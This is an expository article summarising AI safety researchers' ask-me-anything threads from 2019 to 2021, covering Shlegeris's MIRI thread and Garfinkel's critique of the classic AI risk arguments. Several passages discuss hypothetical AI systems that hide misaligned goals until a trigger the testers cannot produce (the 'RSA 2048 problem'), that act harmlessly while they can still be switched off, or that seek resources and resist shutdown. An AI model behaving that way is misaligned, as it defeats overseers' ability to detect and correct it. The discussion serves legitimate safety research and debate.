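# Ask-me-anything threads with AI safety researchers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, 2019–2021

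## What the threads were and who answered

An AMA ("ask me anything") is a public thread in which a named guest answers written questions from any reader. Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, held AMAs on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. LessWrong is a discussion site on reasoning and AI, with many of the same readers. Three of the longest threads were with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Paul Christiano, who had recently left the AI company OpenAI. Readers asked how likely AI was to lead to catastrophe, what research might prevent that, and quite often whether they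 should do the research themselves.

### How an AMA works

The ask-me-anything format came from a section of Reddit called IAmA, according to *Ask Me Anything*, the EA Forum's index of such threads. Gertler (2021) set out the steps in *Running an AMA on the EA Forum*. The guest writes a short post saying who they are, what they would like to discuss, when they will answer, and whether they will answer late questions, then publishes and shares it. Readers leave questions as comments and vote on them, and anyone can reply to any comment. The guest can skip any question.

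Shlegeris followed roughly this pattern in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, before the guide existed. He posted on Friday 15 November 2019, collected questions over the weekend and set aside the following Tuesday to answer them. The same day he posted, *EA Forum AMA* (Bensinger, 2019) pointed LessWrong readers to the thread. Nobody commented on the LessWrong notice, so the whole discussion stayed on the EA Forum.

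Ask-me-anything threads about AI safety began before 2019. Nate Soares opened one on the EA Forum on 10 June 2015, nine days after becoming executive director of MIRI, and answered questions for three hours the next afternoon. One reader asked which part of reducing the risk was most neglected. Soares picked policy work and international coordination. He argued that knowing how to build a safe AI isn't enough, because someone also has to make sure that the safe one gets built, which is much harder during an arms race. The thread reached 128 comments, and MIRI staff held another in October 2016.

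### Who took part

Garfinkel took questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* in July 2020, shortly after the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours released a long interview with him about the case for working on AI risk. Christiano set aside a Friday and a Saturday in spring 2021 to answer questions in *AMA*. By then he was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation for theoretical work. Rohin Shah, the fourth researcher whose views come up often, answered as a guest only in a group session in March 2022, which followed a series of written debates that MIRI had hosted.

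| When the guest answered | Site | Guest | Employer | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2019 | EA Forum | Shlegeris | MIRI | 228 |
| July 2020 | EA Forum | Garfinkel | FHI | 140 |
| 30 April–1 May 2021 | LessWrong and its technical sister site, the Alignment Forum | Christiano | ARC | 197 |
| 2 March 2022 | LessWrong | Christiano, Richard Ngo, Shah, Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky | ARC, OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, MIRI | 199 |

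The comment counts include everybody's comments, jokes and thank-yous among them.

Several other guests of the period worked on AI safety, or paid for it:

- Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, spent a weekend in January 2020 answering questions about law, AI policy and how to make sure that everyone benefits from advanced AI.
- Markus Anderljung of FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI opened a smaller thread in September 2020.
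- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants against global catastrophic risks and especially those from AI, answered from 4 to 7 December 2020.
- Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, began answering on 1 February 2021, a few months after circulating a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive.
- Redwood Research, a new alignment laboratory, answered on 6 and 7 October 2021. Shlegeris had become its chief technology officer, and Christiano sat on its board.

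LessWrong's *AMA* index also has a thread by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and their co-authors on truthful AI.

Shah does not seem to have hosted a thread alone. None appears in the EA Forum's index, in the Alignment Forum's *AMA* index or among Shah's own posts on the EA Forum. This is good evidence but not proof, because the indexes are incomplete (the EA Forum's omits Garfinkel's thread). Shah did comment in other people's threads, including Garfinkel's.

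Most of these people knew each other. A Redwood staff member guessed that about 100 people worldwide were then doing alignment research out of concern about catastrophe, split roughly evenly among dedicated organisations, companies and universities, with about ten working independently. When two guests agree, they may well have discussed the question beforehand, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

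### What their employers were doing

MIRI, in Berkeley, studied what Soares called the technical problems of long-term AI safety. By 2019 much of its work was "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning MIRI kept most new results private unless it saw a reason to publish. Shlegeris divided his time between recruitment and that research, which he could describe only as various kinds of related mathematics and programming. The recruitment work included workshops on AI risk for computer scientists and grants for people to spend three months learning machine learning.

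FHI was a research institute at Oxford University. Its staff worked on AI governance, or how governments and companies should handle the technology, and on what Garfinkel called the "somewhat nebulous area" of macrostrategy, which included the long-term case for prioritizing AI. Max Daniel, who also worked there, wrote in Garfinkel's thread that opinions on AI risk within FHI alone varied about as widely as they could.

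Shah did a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley. The research was on AI systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what the person wants. Shah was still a student when AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* took place in August 2019, and later moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

OpenAI was building some of the most capable language models of the time, including GPT-3. It also had an alignment team, which Christiano had managed and which Jan Leike led after Christiano left. Christiano wanted such teams to apply the best available safety methods to the newest models and learn what that takes in practice. He reasoned that a company might fail at alignment simply by rushing and doing a poor job, even if the problem turned out to be fairly easy.

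### The vocabulary

Readers of the threads need to know a good deal of jargon, of which "existential risk" is the broadest term. Daniel Filan, interviewing Christiano for the podcast AXRP (2021), described it as the risk of extinction, or of something that limits humanity's possibilities about as drastically. Christiano more or less accepted this, though he drew no sharp line and tended to think about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that a danger would destroy.

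Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Garfinkel's example was a house-cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. That goal doesn't rule out throwing away the carpets.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and timelines are estimates of when AGI, or AI of comparable effect, will arrive. People often give a median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was about 2032, asked Cotra how much it would matter if he managed to shift everyone else's median from 2050 to his own. Cotra thought it would matter quite a lot, both to Open Philanthropy's priorities and to people early in their careers.

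Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI, is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. In a continuous takeoff, many intermediate systems appear over a period of years, and people can learn from their smaller failures. In a discontinuous takeoff, one system becomes far more capable than the others in a short time. Someone can expect AGI soon and still expect a gradual takeoff, or expect AGI much later and a sudden one.

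The "classic arguments" are the case for AI risk in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in the essays of Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Very roughly, the arguments are as follows. A system's capability doesn't determine its goals, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Gathering resources and preventing people from switching the system off would help it achieve most goals. If one system becomes overwhelmingly powerful in a sudden takeoff, its makers won't get a second chance to set its goals, so they need to get them right beforehand. Garfinkel's thread was largely about whether these steps are sound.

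Inner alignment is a different worry, and it arises even when the designers choose a good objective. Suppose they reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training happens to be green. The program may learn to look for exits or for green things. Both earn full reward in training, so the designers can't tell which it learned until they test it in a maze with a red exit.

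Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained for. Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts and one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, explained it in Garfinkel's thread by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced humans who pursue many other things. Bergal considered such arguments the best current case for worrying about alignment. When another commenter asked where someone had spelled the argument out properly, Bergal couldn't point to a write-up and wished there were one.

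Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align AGI on the assumption that its builders will use machine learning methods much like today's, with no new theory of intelligence. Redwood Research described most of its work this way. In one project, its staff tried to change a story-writing language model so that it would never continue a story with someone getting injured. They saw the task as analogous to part of the problem of aligning the far more capable systems they were worried about, though they did not expect to be able to apply the resulting process directly to those systems. They also wanted practice with simple methods before trying elaborate ones.

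### Interview or open discussion?

The rules of the format don't settle how much people other than the guest should talk. This came up in Garfinkel's thread, when a commenter, aogara, posted a reading list on AI risk written for a friend and asked how other people introduce the subject. Another reader suggested moving that to a separate thread, to keep this one for questions to Garfinkel and his answers. The commenter moved it, then asked what AMAs were for in general, leaning towards treating them as the start of a wider discussion and citing Shlegeris's thread as a good example.

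Will Bradshaw, by contrast, leaned toward having other readers hold off near the top of a comment chain and feel freer to reply further down. Bradshaw compared an AMA to the mingling after a talk, where it's odd and a bit annoying if you ask the speaker a question and a stranger answers first, but nobody minds a stranger joining in after some back-and-forth.

They did not settle it, and the guests had different preferences. Garfinkel invited people to use his thread just to talk about the podcast episode, and the Long-Term Future Fund asked for "free-form discussion" as well as questions. The longer threads turned into discussions. Some of their most detailed comments come from people other than the guest, so when someone is reported to have "said in the AMA" that something is true, it is worth checking who wrote the comment.

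### How much weight an answer can bear

Every comment is dated, so the threads are useful for checking what people believed before later events could affect their memories. In early 2021, one reader asked Cotra to imagine that transformative AI had arrived in 2025 and to say what had happened. Cotra did not expect it that early, but guessed that it would be a scaled-up model that predicts language or code, perhaps with some simple planning or search on top, and possibly a coding model that quickly trained more powerful successors. The guess is fairly specific, and revising it in hindsight would leave a mismatch with the replies around it.

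The threads also include opinions that had not appeared in papers. Christiano said there was a big gap between what he had written up and what he would like to write up, and he thought the same was true of many ideas at MIRI. An AMA comment may be the fullest public statement of some of these views.

The drawback is that the answers are quick. Christiano called all his thoughts in the thread "half-baked" and warned that he was sometimes judging work he did not know well. A Redwood Research staff member put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%, falling to 15% if the world did twice as much good alignment research and rising to 35% if it did half as much. The staff member added that the second and third figures were made up on the spot and might change noticeably after two hours of thought. Those two figures show that the writer considered the research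 important, but I would be wary of using them in any calculation.

Shlegeris said that his replies were his own views and that he would not run them past anyone else at MIRI. O'Keefe also answered in a personal capacity, so neither guest's replies are statements of an employer's position.

Unanswered questions are harder to interpret. Shlegeris could not discuss much of his research, and most guests ran out of time. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, promised a careful reply to one question and drafted a long one, but gave up on publishing it because the situation it described kept changing. A reader who saw only that the reply was missing might have thought he was avoiding the question.

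Guests are least reliable when they describe what other people used to think. Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier, people around him had expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly, but he added that this memory might be exaggerated. Daniel, who had moved in the same circles, replied that Garfinkel's account mostly did not match his own memory.

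## Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, November 2019

Shlegeris, who was recruiting for the field, began his thread by noting that whichever research direction someone chose, at least half of the experts would think it misguided. Readers asked him to defend his own direction, which was MIRI's.

### The case for MIRI's approach

Shlegeris argued that if nobody did anything differently, companies would build very capable AI out of ordinary machine learning, probably with some form of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that does further learning of its own. Nobody would be able to interpret the system, so nobody could check which goal it had learned or correct a wrong one, which is the inner alignment problem. The system would then start to improve itself, and its goals would shift by accident as it did. Shlegeris compared this to trying to make a physicist by giving a ten-year-old mind-altering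 drugs and the ability to do brain surgery on themselves. He thought that neither better transparency tools nor adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it misbehave) would fix the problem, and that the only hope was to understand such systems much better before building them.

One reader pointed out that this is a case against the current approach, and that a positive case would sound more like "Here is such an approach and why it could work." The reader asked whether Shlegeris saw a strong argument for some particular piece of MIRI's work, or thought that many different proposals were about equally likely to succeed. He didn't answer. The objection is a good one, because even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that somebody needs a new idea. His account of joining MIRI doesn't supply a positive case either. He said he joined without his own strong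 model of why the work made sense. His reasons were that Soares had impressed him on computer science and physics, Yudkowsky seemed very smart in writing, and MIRI needed people who could recruit and knew functional programming.

Another of his answers is harder to square with the argument. Asked which ideas about AI safety deserved to be better known, Shlegeris sketched a way to make machine learning systems safe after all, with four components:

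- limits on which machine learning techniques the developers use
- a pressure during training that pushes the model towards being easier to understand
- interpretability techniques, which let people work out what a neural network is computing
- an adversarial setup, in which the developers use the system itself to look for questions that would make it behave unacceptably.

If one component is strong, the others can be weaker. For example, a model that training has made fairly transparent needs less powerful interpretability tools. He thought the adversarial part could become good enough to catch a system that had the wrong goal and wasn't hiding it, but a deceptive system would be harder to catch. He mentioned the "RSA 2048 problem", apparently meaning that such a system could behave well until it saw something its testers can't produce, like the factors of a 2048-bit number of the kind used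 in cryptography. Only strong interpretability would solve this problem.

He dismissed transparency and adversarial training in the first answer and relied on both in the second. The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, since the first was about business as usual and the second restricts the machine learning. He also acknowledged that prosaic alignment might work at an extra cost, perhaps a billion dollars spent on human feedback, so he wanted people who worried about alignment to hold important positions at the leading AI companies. Christiano was much more optimistic about prosaic alignment than MIRI was.

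### Timelines, takeoff and extinction

Shlegeris said that he would probably not be working on AI safety if he thought there was less than a 30% chance of AGI within 50 years. He didn't say how far above that threshold his own estimate was. He expected the world to change radically within a century in any case, and wanted to work on whichever change would matter first. If AGI were far off, something else might well come before it, such as whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer). This surprised one commenter, who put the chance of AGI within 50 years only a little above 30% but could think of few other technologies that would transform the world in the next hundred years, and expected even those to advance slowly without AI's help.

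He listed other things that would make him stop. One was a solution that Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive) all accepted. Another was a world in which people had plenty of warning, because misaligned systems did fairly bad things, short of a global catastrophe, well before anyone could build one that would kill everybody.

Shlegeris felt "very confused" about takeoff. His rough mathematical models of AI progress mostly predicted continuous progress, and AI Impacts had moved him toward the same view by cataloguing technologies whose efficiency never jumped suddenly. But sometimes it seemed to him that something has to "click" before a system becomes smart in an important way. He found Christiano persuasive on slow takeoff when they talked, but he also found his MIRI colleagues somewhat persuasive when they argued for fast takeoff.

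A reader asked whether researchers would solve alignment in time. Shlegeris didn't much like the question. He said that the first rocket to the moon either gets there or doesn't, and that whether someone has "solved" rocket alignment beforehand is less interesting. He suggested asking instead what share of the resources that AI systems control will end up serving human purposes. He was not sure whether he would bet for or against humans going extinct within 100 years because of misaligned AGI. Taken literally, that puts the probability near a half, which is very high for someone who found the opposing arguments on takeoff persuasive.

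### Research in private

Since MIRI published little of its new work, one reader asked whether it was losing criticism it needed. Shlegeris worried very little about losing comments from people who wouldn't have engaged deeply anyway. He cited Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had found that nearly all the useful criticism of his own organisation came from a few well-informed people. Long conversations with such people, including Christiano, hadn't changed MIRI's strategy much, although individual researchers often changed their minds. Physicists have had time to learn which kinds of argument tend to go wrong, and Shlegeris didn't think alignment researchers had comparable experience. People with different intuitions might therefore do better to work separately for a while and see who made progress.

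Shlegeris acknowledged that talking less to critics probably made it more likely that MIRI was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking. He was more bothered that MIRI had lost the help of outsiders who might have contributed to its research, as Christiano had done significantly in the past.

The claim that outside views rarely changed MIRI's strategy is the weak point. It implies that MIRI would lose little by hearing fewer of them, but outside views would also rarely change the strategy of an organisation that was wrong and didn't listen. Donors didn't seem to mind the policy. Shlegeris had expected more of them to leave, but MIRI raised significantly more in 2017, the year the policy began, than before. His colleague Rob Bensinger warned against reading much into the increase, because cryptocurrency prices had also risen sharply that year.

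### The argument about decision theory

Decision theory was Shlegeris's example of a subject on which MIRI got very little from talking to academics. It also produced the longest exchange in the thread, between Garfinkel and Bensinger. Garfinkel thought philosophers and people in AI safety were mostly asking different questions. Philosophers usually want a criterion for what makes a decision rational, while people in AI safety usually want a procedure that a person or a machine could follow to make decisions. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one expected to cause the best results. You can accept that criterion and still decline to build a machine that applies it case by case, if one using another procedure would get better results.

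They tested this on a case called Bomb. A predictor who is wrong about once in a trillion times puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he expects you to open it, and a bomb if he expects you not to. You walk in and see the bomb. Under CDT, you should leave the box shut. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which MIRI favours, you should choose as though you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it occurs, including in the predictor's forecast. So you should open the box and die, because people who decide that way almost always find the million.

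Garfinkel thought an act can't be rational if you know it will make things horribly worse. He agreed that it might be rational to take a pill beforehand that turned you into someone who opens the box. In his view, that only means it can be rational to commit yourself to a later irrational act, much as a utilitarian can think that people shouldn't calculate utilities.

Bensinger's best reply was that FDT leaves you with more of whatever you value, since following CDT means giving up the million in nearly every case to avoid the bomb in one case in a trillion. CDT even recommends replacing itself with another rule for future decisions. That rule also sometimes makes things worse, so it lacks the feature that made CDT attractive, and it still earns you less than FDT.

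Garfinkel concluded that the choice comes down to intuition. It probably matters less for AI in practice than the length of the exchange suggests. Garfinkel guessed that the rival criteria would mostly recommend similar designs, though he became less sure as the exchange went on. Bensinger said that MIRI studied decision theory to understand reasoning, not to find a theory to build into an AI.

### Why the groups stopped persuading each other

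Shlegeris agreed with one reader's impression that safety groups were pursuing very different agendas and had written down few arguments for why theirs should come first. Plenty of people had short documents defending their approach, but basically nobody had a long one that dealt thoroughly with the criticisms. He guessed that the groups had decided they were unlikely to convince each other and had gone their own ways. Secrecy made it worse, because some of their beliefs rested on arguments they were reluctant to share. He had recently talked to a researcher who worked elsewhere, and neither could tell the other certain things they knew from work. He said it felt as if they were two people sliding on ice who had pushed off from each other and could no longer correct course.

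He found this "kind of concerning", but he also thought that a field should sometimes split up for a few years. Other commenters disagreed about how bad it was:

- One thought the agendas differed less than they appeared to. Many of the proposed remedies for mesa-optimisation, for instance, resembled older remedies for what people used to call "daemons". The commenter preferred running several efforts in parallel to agreeing on a single best one.
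- Another wanted the disagreements out in public for the sake of newcomers, who have to choose an agenda and may be fairly impartial judges.
- A third doubted that the groups had neglected each other at all. MIRI's leaders and Christiano had argued for more than 25 hours over the years, perhaps more than 100, and could state each other's views reasonably well.

Shlegeris hoped that the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, was helping people follow each other's work. The newsletter's author doubted this in a comment. His name is missing from the surviving copies, but the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* credits the newsletter to Shah. Shah often mentioned a highlighted paper to other safety researchers and found that they hadn't heard of it, or had misunderstood it in a way that reading the summary would have corrected. Junior researchers knew more than he expected. He called the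 evidence very anecdotal and added that he probably wouldn't notice when somebody knew a paper because of the newsletter.

Some of the missing arguments did get written down two years later, in the debates that MIRI hosted as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

### Hiring, retraining and advice

In November 2018 Shlegeris had written that MIRI would like to hire dozens of engineers and would probably hire about ten in the next year. A reader who could find only two new hires asked what had happened. Shlegeris said MIRI had hired around five, so he had been off by a factor of two. He had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier, because small differences in ability had large effects on output. The engineers wrote abstract code in Haskell, a functional programming language, and had few managers to tell them what to work on. MIRI had also started offering internships and trials before full-time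 jobs, which slowed hiring.

Only three people had received grants through the retraining programme to study machine learning. Shlegeris had met all of them through recruiting, and two had finished. Both replicated several papers on deep reinforcement learning. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other took a data science job but still hoped to move into safety later. That is a decent result, but two people picked by a recruiter are weak evidence about whether retraining works in general.

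Shlegeris advised software engineers to get very good at a wide range of computing, especially early on, and to follow their interests more than they might think they should. He also advised them to stay flexible, because he thought someone who could leave an ordinary job for an important one within two months, and who was seriously weighing their options, had about twice the expected impact. He suggested taking a Haskell job in case MIRI wanted to hire them later, though he admitted that it felt awkward to recommend a plan aimed at a single employer.

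He was less encouraging to machine learning students. Most of the safety research he saw from "pretty good" students wasn't relevant to the core difficulties, and he thought they might have done better by first becoming excellent at machine learning. Richard Ngo broadly sympathised but made an exception for interpretability, where getting really good seemed valuable even without a specific plan for applying it to safety. Ngo's exception looks sensible, since so much of Shlegeris's own sketch depended on interpretability.

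A reader asked what was left for people who didn't feel smart or committed enough to follow advice aimed at the most talented. Shlegeris suggested improving local effective altruism groups. A commenter called Aidan argued at greater length that the priority careers recommended by 80,000 Hours were out of reach for almost everyone and that most people had to work out a useful path for themselves. Brenton, who worked at 80,000 Hours, agreed that people should think independently but said that the paths were broader than they looked. The organisation's job board listed 161 roles under AI policy alone.

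### Rating the Long-Term Future Fund

Another reader wanted to know how donations to the Long-Term Future Fund compared with donations to MIRI, preferably as a decimal. Shlegeris looked through the fund's grants from April and August 2019, left out those to organisations such as MIRI itself, and sorted the rest by how good they seemed relative to giving MIRI the money. About 40% were worth half as much, 40% were worth the same, 7% were worth three times as much, and 3% did as much harm as a donation to MIRI would do good:

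0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.07 × 3 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.78

So he estimated that the fund was 78% as good as MIRI. His shares add up to only 90%, so the estimate gives no value to the remaining tenth of the grants. If that tenth resembled the rest, the answer would be about 87%. Over a quarter of the 78% comes from the few grants he rated three times as good as MIRI. He told readers to take all this with a grain of salt, and another reason for caution is that he was comparing the fund with his own employer.

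### What became of MIRI's research

When a reader asked what he might regret by 2040, Shlegeris said he was making two big bets, that alignment might become really important within a couple of decades and that MIRI's approach was the one to work on. The first bet has held up well. MIRI gave up on much of the second about thirteen months later. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017, which were the core of its nondisclosed work and had excited its leaders most. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling them back. MIRI quoted Soares as saying they had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on them.

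MIRI continued its older, more public theoretical research on the foundations of agency, and that year it highlighted Scott Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its environment. The failure of the secret research doesn't settle whether keeping it secret was a mistake. It might have failed in public too, and outsiders who never saw it can't easily judge whether more criticism would have exposed the problems earlier.

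By 2024 MIRI had given up on technical research as its main route to safety. Malo Bourgon (2024), by then MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now put communications and policy first, to seek an international halt to the development of AI smarter than humans.

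Shlegeris had by then left MIRI's approach behind too, for prosaic alignment at Redwood Research.

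## Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute, July 2020

Eight months after arguing with Bensinger about decision theory in Shlegeris's thread, Garfinkel opened his own thread. In it, he defended his doubts about the best-known arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe.

The occasion for the AMA was *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview of more than two and a half hours that 80,000 Hours released on 9 July. In it, Garfinkel explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He still ranked AI safety and governance as high priorities and wanted the field to keep growing. But he was uncomfortable that so many people were changing careers because of arguments that few sceptics had examined point by point. Some newer arguments seemed more plausible to him, but many of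 them existed only as a couple of recent blog posts.

### The argument, step by step

Garfinkel expected AI to take over more tasks year by year while individual systems slowly became more general, rather than the sudden takeoff by one system that the classic case starts with. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would probably already be better than people at most things, and it would share the world with many other very capable systems. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, he also objected to the classic story in which a system repeatedly rewrites its own code, getting better at it each time, until it is overwhelmingly powerful. Machine learning systems get most of their abilities from a long training process that uses huge amounts of data and computing power, so a quick edit to the code matters much less.

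Garfinkel accepted the next step, the "orthogonality thesis" that capability doesn't determine goals. But he rejected a picture that often came with it, in which developers make systems more and more intelligent and have to work out separately, before some deadline, which goals to put in. In practice, he said, training shapes goals and capabilities together. The developers of his dust-minimising cleaning robot would see that the goal was a mistake well before the simulated robot had learned to take over the world and, he thought, probably before it could turn a door knob.

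A reader brought up Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose method of scoring positions looks fairly separate from its raw computing power. Garfinkel agreed that adding a minus sign somewhere in the code might produce a program that tries to lose and is quite good at it. So goals and capabilities can be separated to some degree. He claimed only that most changes during training affect both.

The last step is "instrumental convergence", the claim that most goals would give a system reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. He accepted this too, as a claim about possible systems, but argued that engineers don't choose designs at random. Most ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open, yet airlines don't fly with open windows. On Hear This Idea, he later gave the example of a toy train being taught to stop just before a fork in the track. If people add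 a million more forks further on, most of the train's possible journeys go past the stopping point, but teaching it to stop there is no harder.

I find this convincing against the bare statistical argument, but less so against inner alignment worries, because a neural network's goals are harder to observe than whether a window is open or where a train stopped.

Garfinkel therefore thought an accidental catastrophe would require both that alignment methods that look promising still produce murderous systems and that people fail to notice until they have already built one. He doubted both conditions would hold. He thought a method for learning human preferences would have to be terrible to yield a system willing to commit mass murder, although he allowed that mesa-optimisation might count against this. If a method tended to produce deceptive systems, he expected people to see failed or harmless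 deceptions early on, because gradual progress would give them countless training runs, over several years and in many uses, in which to see the problem.

The two conditions aren't independent, though. If a method fails by producing systems that hide their goals, people are less likely to notice the failure.

### What readers objected to

A commenter called Elliot pressed this point. Elliot understood Yudkowsky's worry to be that a system could look perfectly aligned while it was weaker than people, with some small error appearing only after it had taken over. Garfinkel replied that alignment could be very hard and the risk of accidents still low, because people who didn't know how to make a safe city-planning system wouldn't deploy one. But in Elliot's scenario the developers think they do know how. Garfinkel's reply works only if they discover their mistake in time, so it depends on the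 expectation of gradual progress. He acknowledged this, and agreed that the risk would be higher if progress were sudden.

Elliot also asked whether several misaligned systems might keep each other in check. Garfinkel wouldn't count on that, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out. He saw the benefit of gradual progress as the chance to learn by trial and error.

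Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, used Garfinkel's own premise to argue against him. If developers can't separate a system's goals from its capabilities, they may know exactly which goals they want and still be unable to build a system that has them. People would then have to hold off on building AGI even though they knew how, which could be a hard coordination problem.

Garfinkel granted the logic but wasn't very worried. Companies had strong commercial reasons to move beyond hand-written reward functions, since so many useful products need a system that learns what people want. If they somehow failed, deploying a very powerful system with a hand-written goal would be obviously suicidal, and nobody has an incentive to destroy themselves knowingly. That left him with two ways for humanity to go extinct:

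- States build such systems as doomsday machines, to deter attack, and someone eventually uses one.
- The technology spreads until a group that wants to destroy the world gets hold of it.

He considered both unlikely, because states would be slow to replace nuclear deterrence with something so hard to demonstrate, and because few people want to end the world.

This reply covers people who know that a system is deadly, but not people who think it is probably fine. In 2023 Garfinkel described how competition over search engines had pushed Microsoft and Google's parent company to release chatbots sooner than they otherwise would have. He still couldn't imagine an American company trying to beat another by releasing something it thought had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but he found it much easier to imagine one dismissing a speculative 0.25% chance.

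The most technical exchange was with a commenter called Ofer, who saw no reason why the classic arguments should fail for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. As an example, Ofer asked whether the algorithm that picks posts for a Facebook user's feed would become dangerous if the company trained it to maximise engagement, with far more data and computing power.

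Garfinkel thought not. He assumed that the reward was something like the length of a browsing session. He thought the algorithm might cause addiction or polarisation, but would have no long-term aims because sessions are short. To learn to manipulate the outside world, it would also have to try a great many strategies that earned very low rewards, and people would notice strange behaviour long before it could kill anyone.

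Ofer answered that Facebook wouldn't want such a short horizon. A nasty post might draw a user into hours of argument and then put them off the site for months. Training on session length would reward that outcome, so the company has a reason to reward long-run engagement instead. Ofer added that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid doing anything alarming while people could still switch it off, and that no one could be very confident about whether it would do something conspicuous before it was that intelligent. Garfinkel did not reply. Ofer's point about horizons is a good one, since it removes the assumption that did most to make the algorithm look harmless. Garfinkel's point about exploration is harder to dismiss, and neither of them knew how the real algorithm worked.

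Several other questions went unanswered. One reader pointed out that the builder of a bad cleaning robot wants to fix it, but a company that runs a feed, an advertising system or a trading program may profit from the harm this does to other people. This is a serious gap in the argument, because noticing a fault only helps if somebody wants to correct it. Garfinkel also did not say whether Bostrom or Yudkowsky had responded to his criticisms.

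Garfinkel did accept a friendlier reading from Sammy Martin, who thought the old arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. He said he didn't think the orthogonality or instrumental convergence theses were false, only that they were "not nearly sufficient" to show a high risk. He was still drawn to the intuition behind them, that people couldn't stop systems more powerful than themselves and that such systems' goals might differ from human goals in subtle but extremely important ways.

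### Garfinkel's numbers

Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, had given about 10% for unaligned AI in *The Precipice* a few months earlier, so Garfinkel's figure was ten to a hundred times lower. A commenter who kept a database of such estimates said it was the second lowest he had seen. Garfinkel thought it was still more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

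The same commenter asked whether that 0.1–1% came from the classic scenarios, slower failures like those Christiano had described, deliberate misuse, or just a residual sense that something so big might go badly wrong. Garfinkel didn't answer this either. A breakdown would have been useful because nearly all of his published criticism was about accidents with a single powerful system.

He was more confident that AI would be economically important. He gave a 50–75% chance that an economist in 2100 would say AI had added at least as much to American productivity growth between 2010 and 2100 as electricity did between 1900 and 1940. His main reason was that such technologies take a long time to raise productivity. Inventors built the first serious electric motors in the mid-nineteenth century, but electricity had little effect on productivity until the early twentieth, and computers had no noticeable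 effect until the 1990s. Another commenter would have said 25–30% for AI in particular. Garfinkel admitted that he didn't have "a very principled reason" for his figure.

He gave little weight to forecasts that use the growth of computing power to predict when AI will match people. He doubted that better hardware alone would be enough to automate everything people do. If research mattered about as much as hardware, a forecast based on hardware would be of limited use. He also wasn't sure that anyone could predict how much computing power would be enough. His view now looks too dismissive. Much of the progress in language models since 2020 has come from larger training runs, although better methods and data also contributed a great deal.

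### Would it change what anyone does?

Garfinkel called the question of a sudden jump one of the biggest cruxes in how worried people should be. Kokotajlo was thinking of writing a defence of the sudden-jump view, and asked what difference it would make if he tripled everyone's credence in it. Garfinkel hoped it would affect how much attention effective altruists gave to AI and which risks they studied, but he had no more concrete picture. Kokotajlo guessed it shouldn't change what people did by more than about 10%, and went on with other work.

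Garfinkel's conclusions about priorities were also less radical than his criticism might suggest. If progress is gradual, political instability and lasting bad institutions become more important relative to accidents. But those problems may be much harder to solve than alignment. Avoiding them might take international institutions far stronger than any so far, while some amount of technical research would presumably be enough for alignment. He thought it at least plausible that researchers should concentrate on the sudden scenario even if it was unlikely, and said this gave him "some not-fully-worked-out discomfort".

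He was fairly positive about AI policy jobs in government. Private companies might go on doing most of the research, but he expected governments to become much more active once serious threats appeared. Only governments can pass binding safety rules or make treaties. He thought people could do governance work without a technical degree, but that nearly all of them should learn the core concepts of machine learning. He recommended starting with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* rather than *Superintelligence*, which he still considered important for anyone digging into the arguments.

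### Had people really become less worried?

One reader asked whether something had gone wrong in the way effective altruists came to prioritise AI. Garfinkel thought so, but couldn't say what. He recalled that a few years earlier, people had wondered whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time they graduated. Since about 2017, he said, people had become less confident in very short timelines and sudden jumps, and there was "less of a doom-y vibe".

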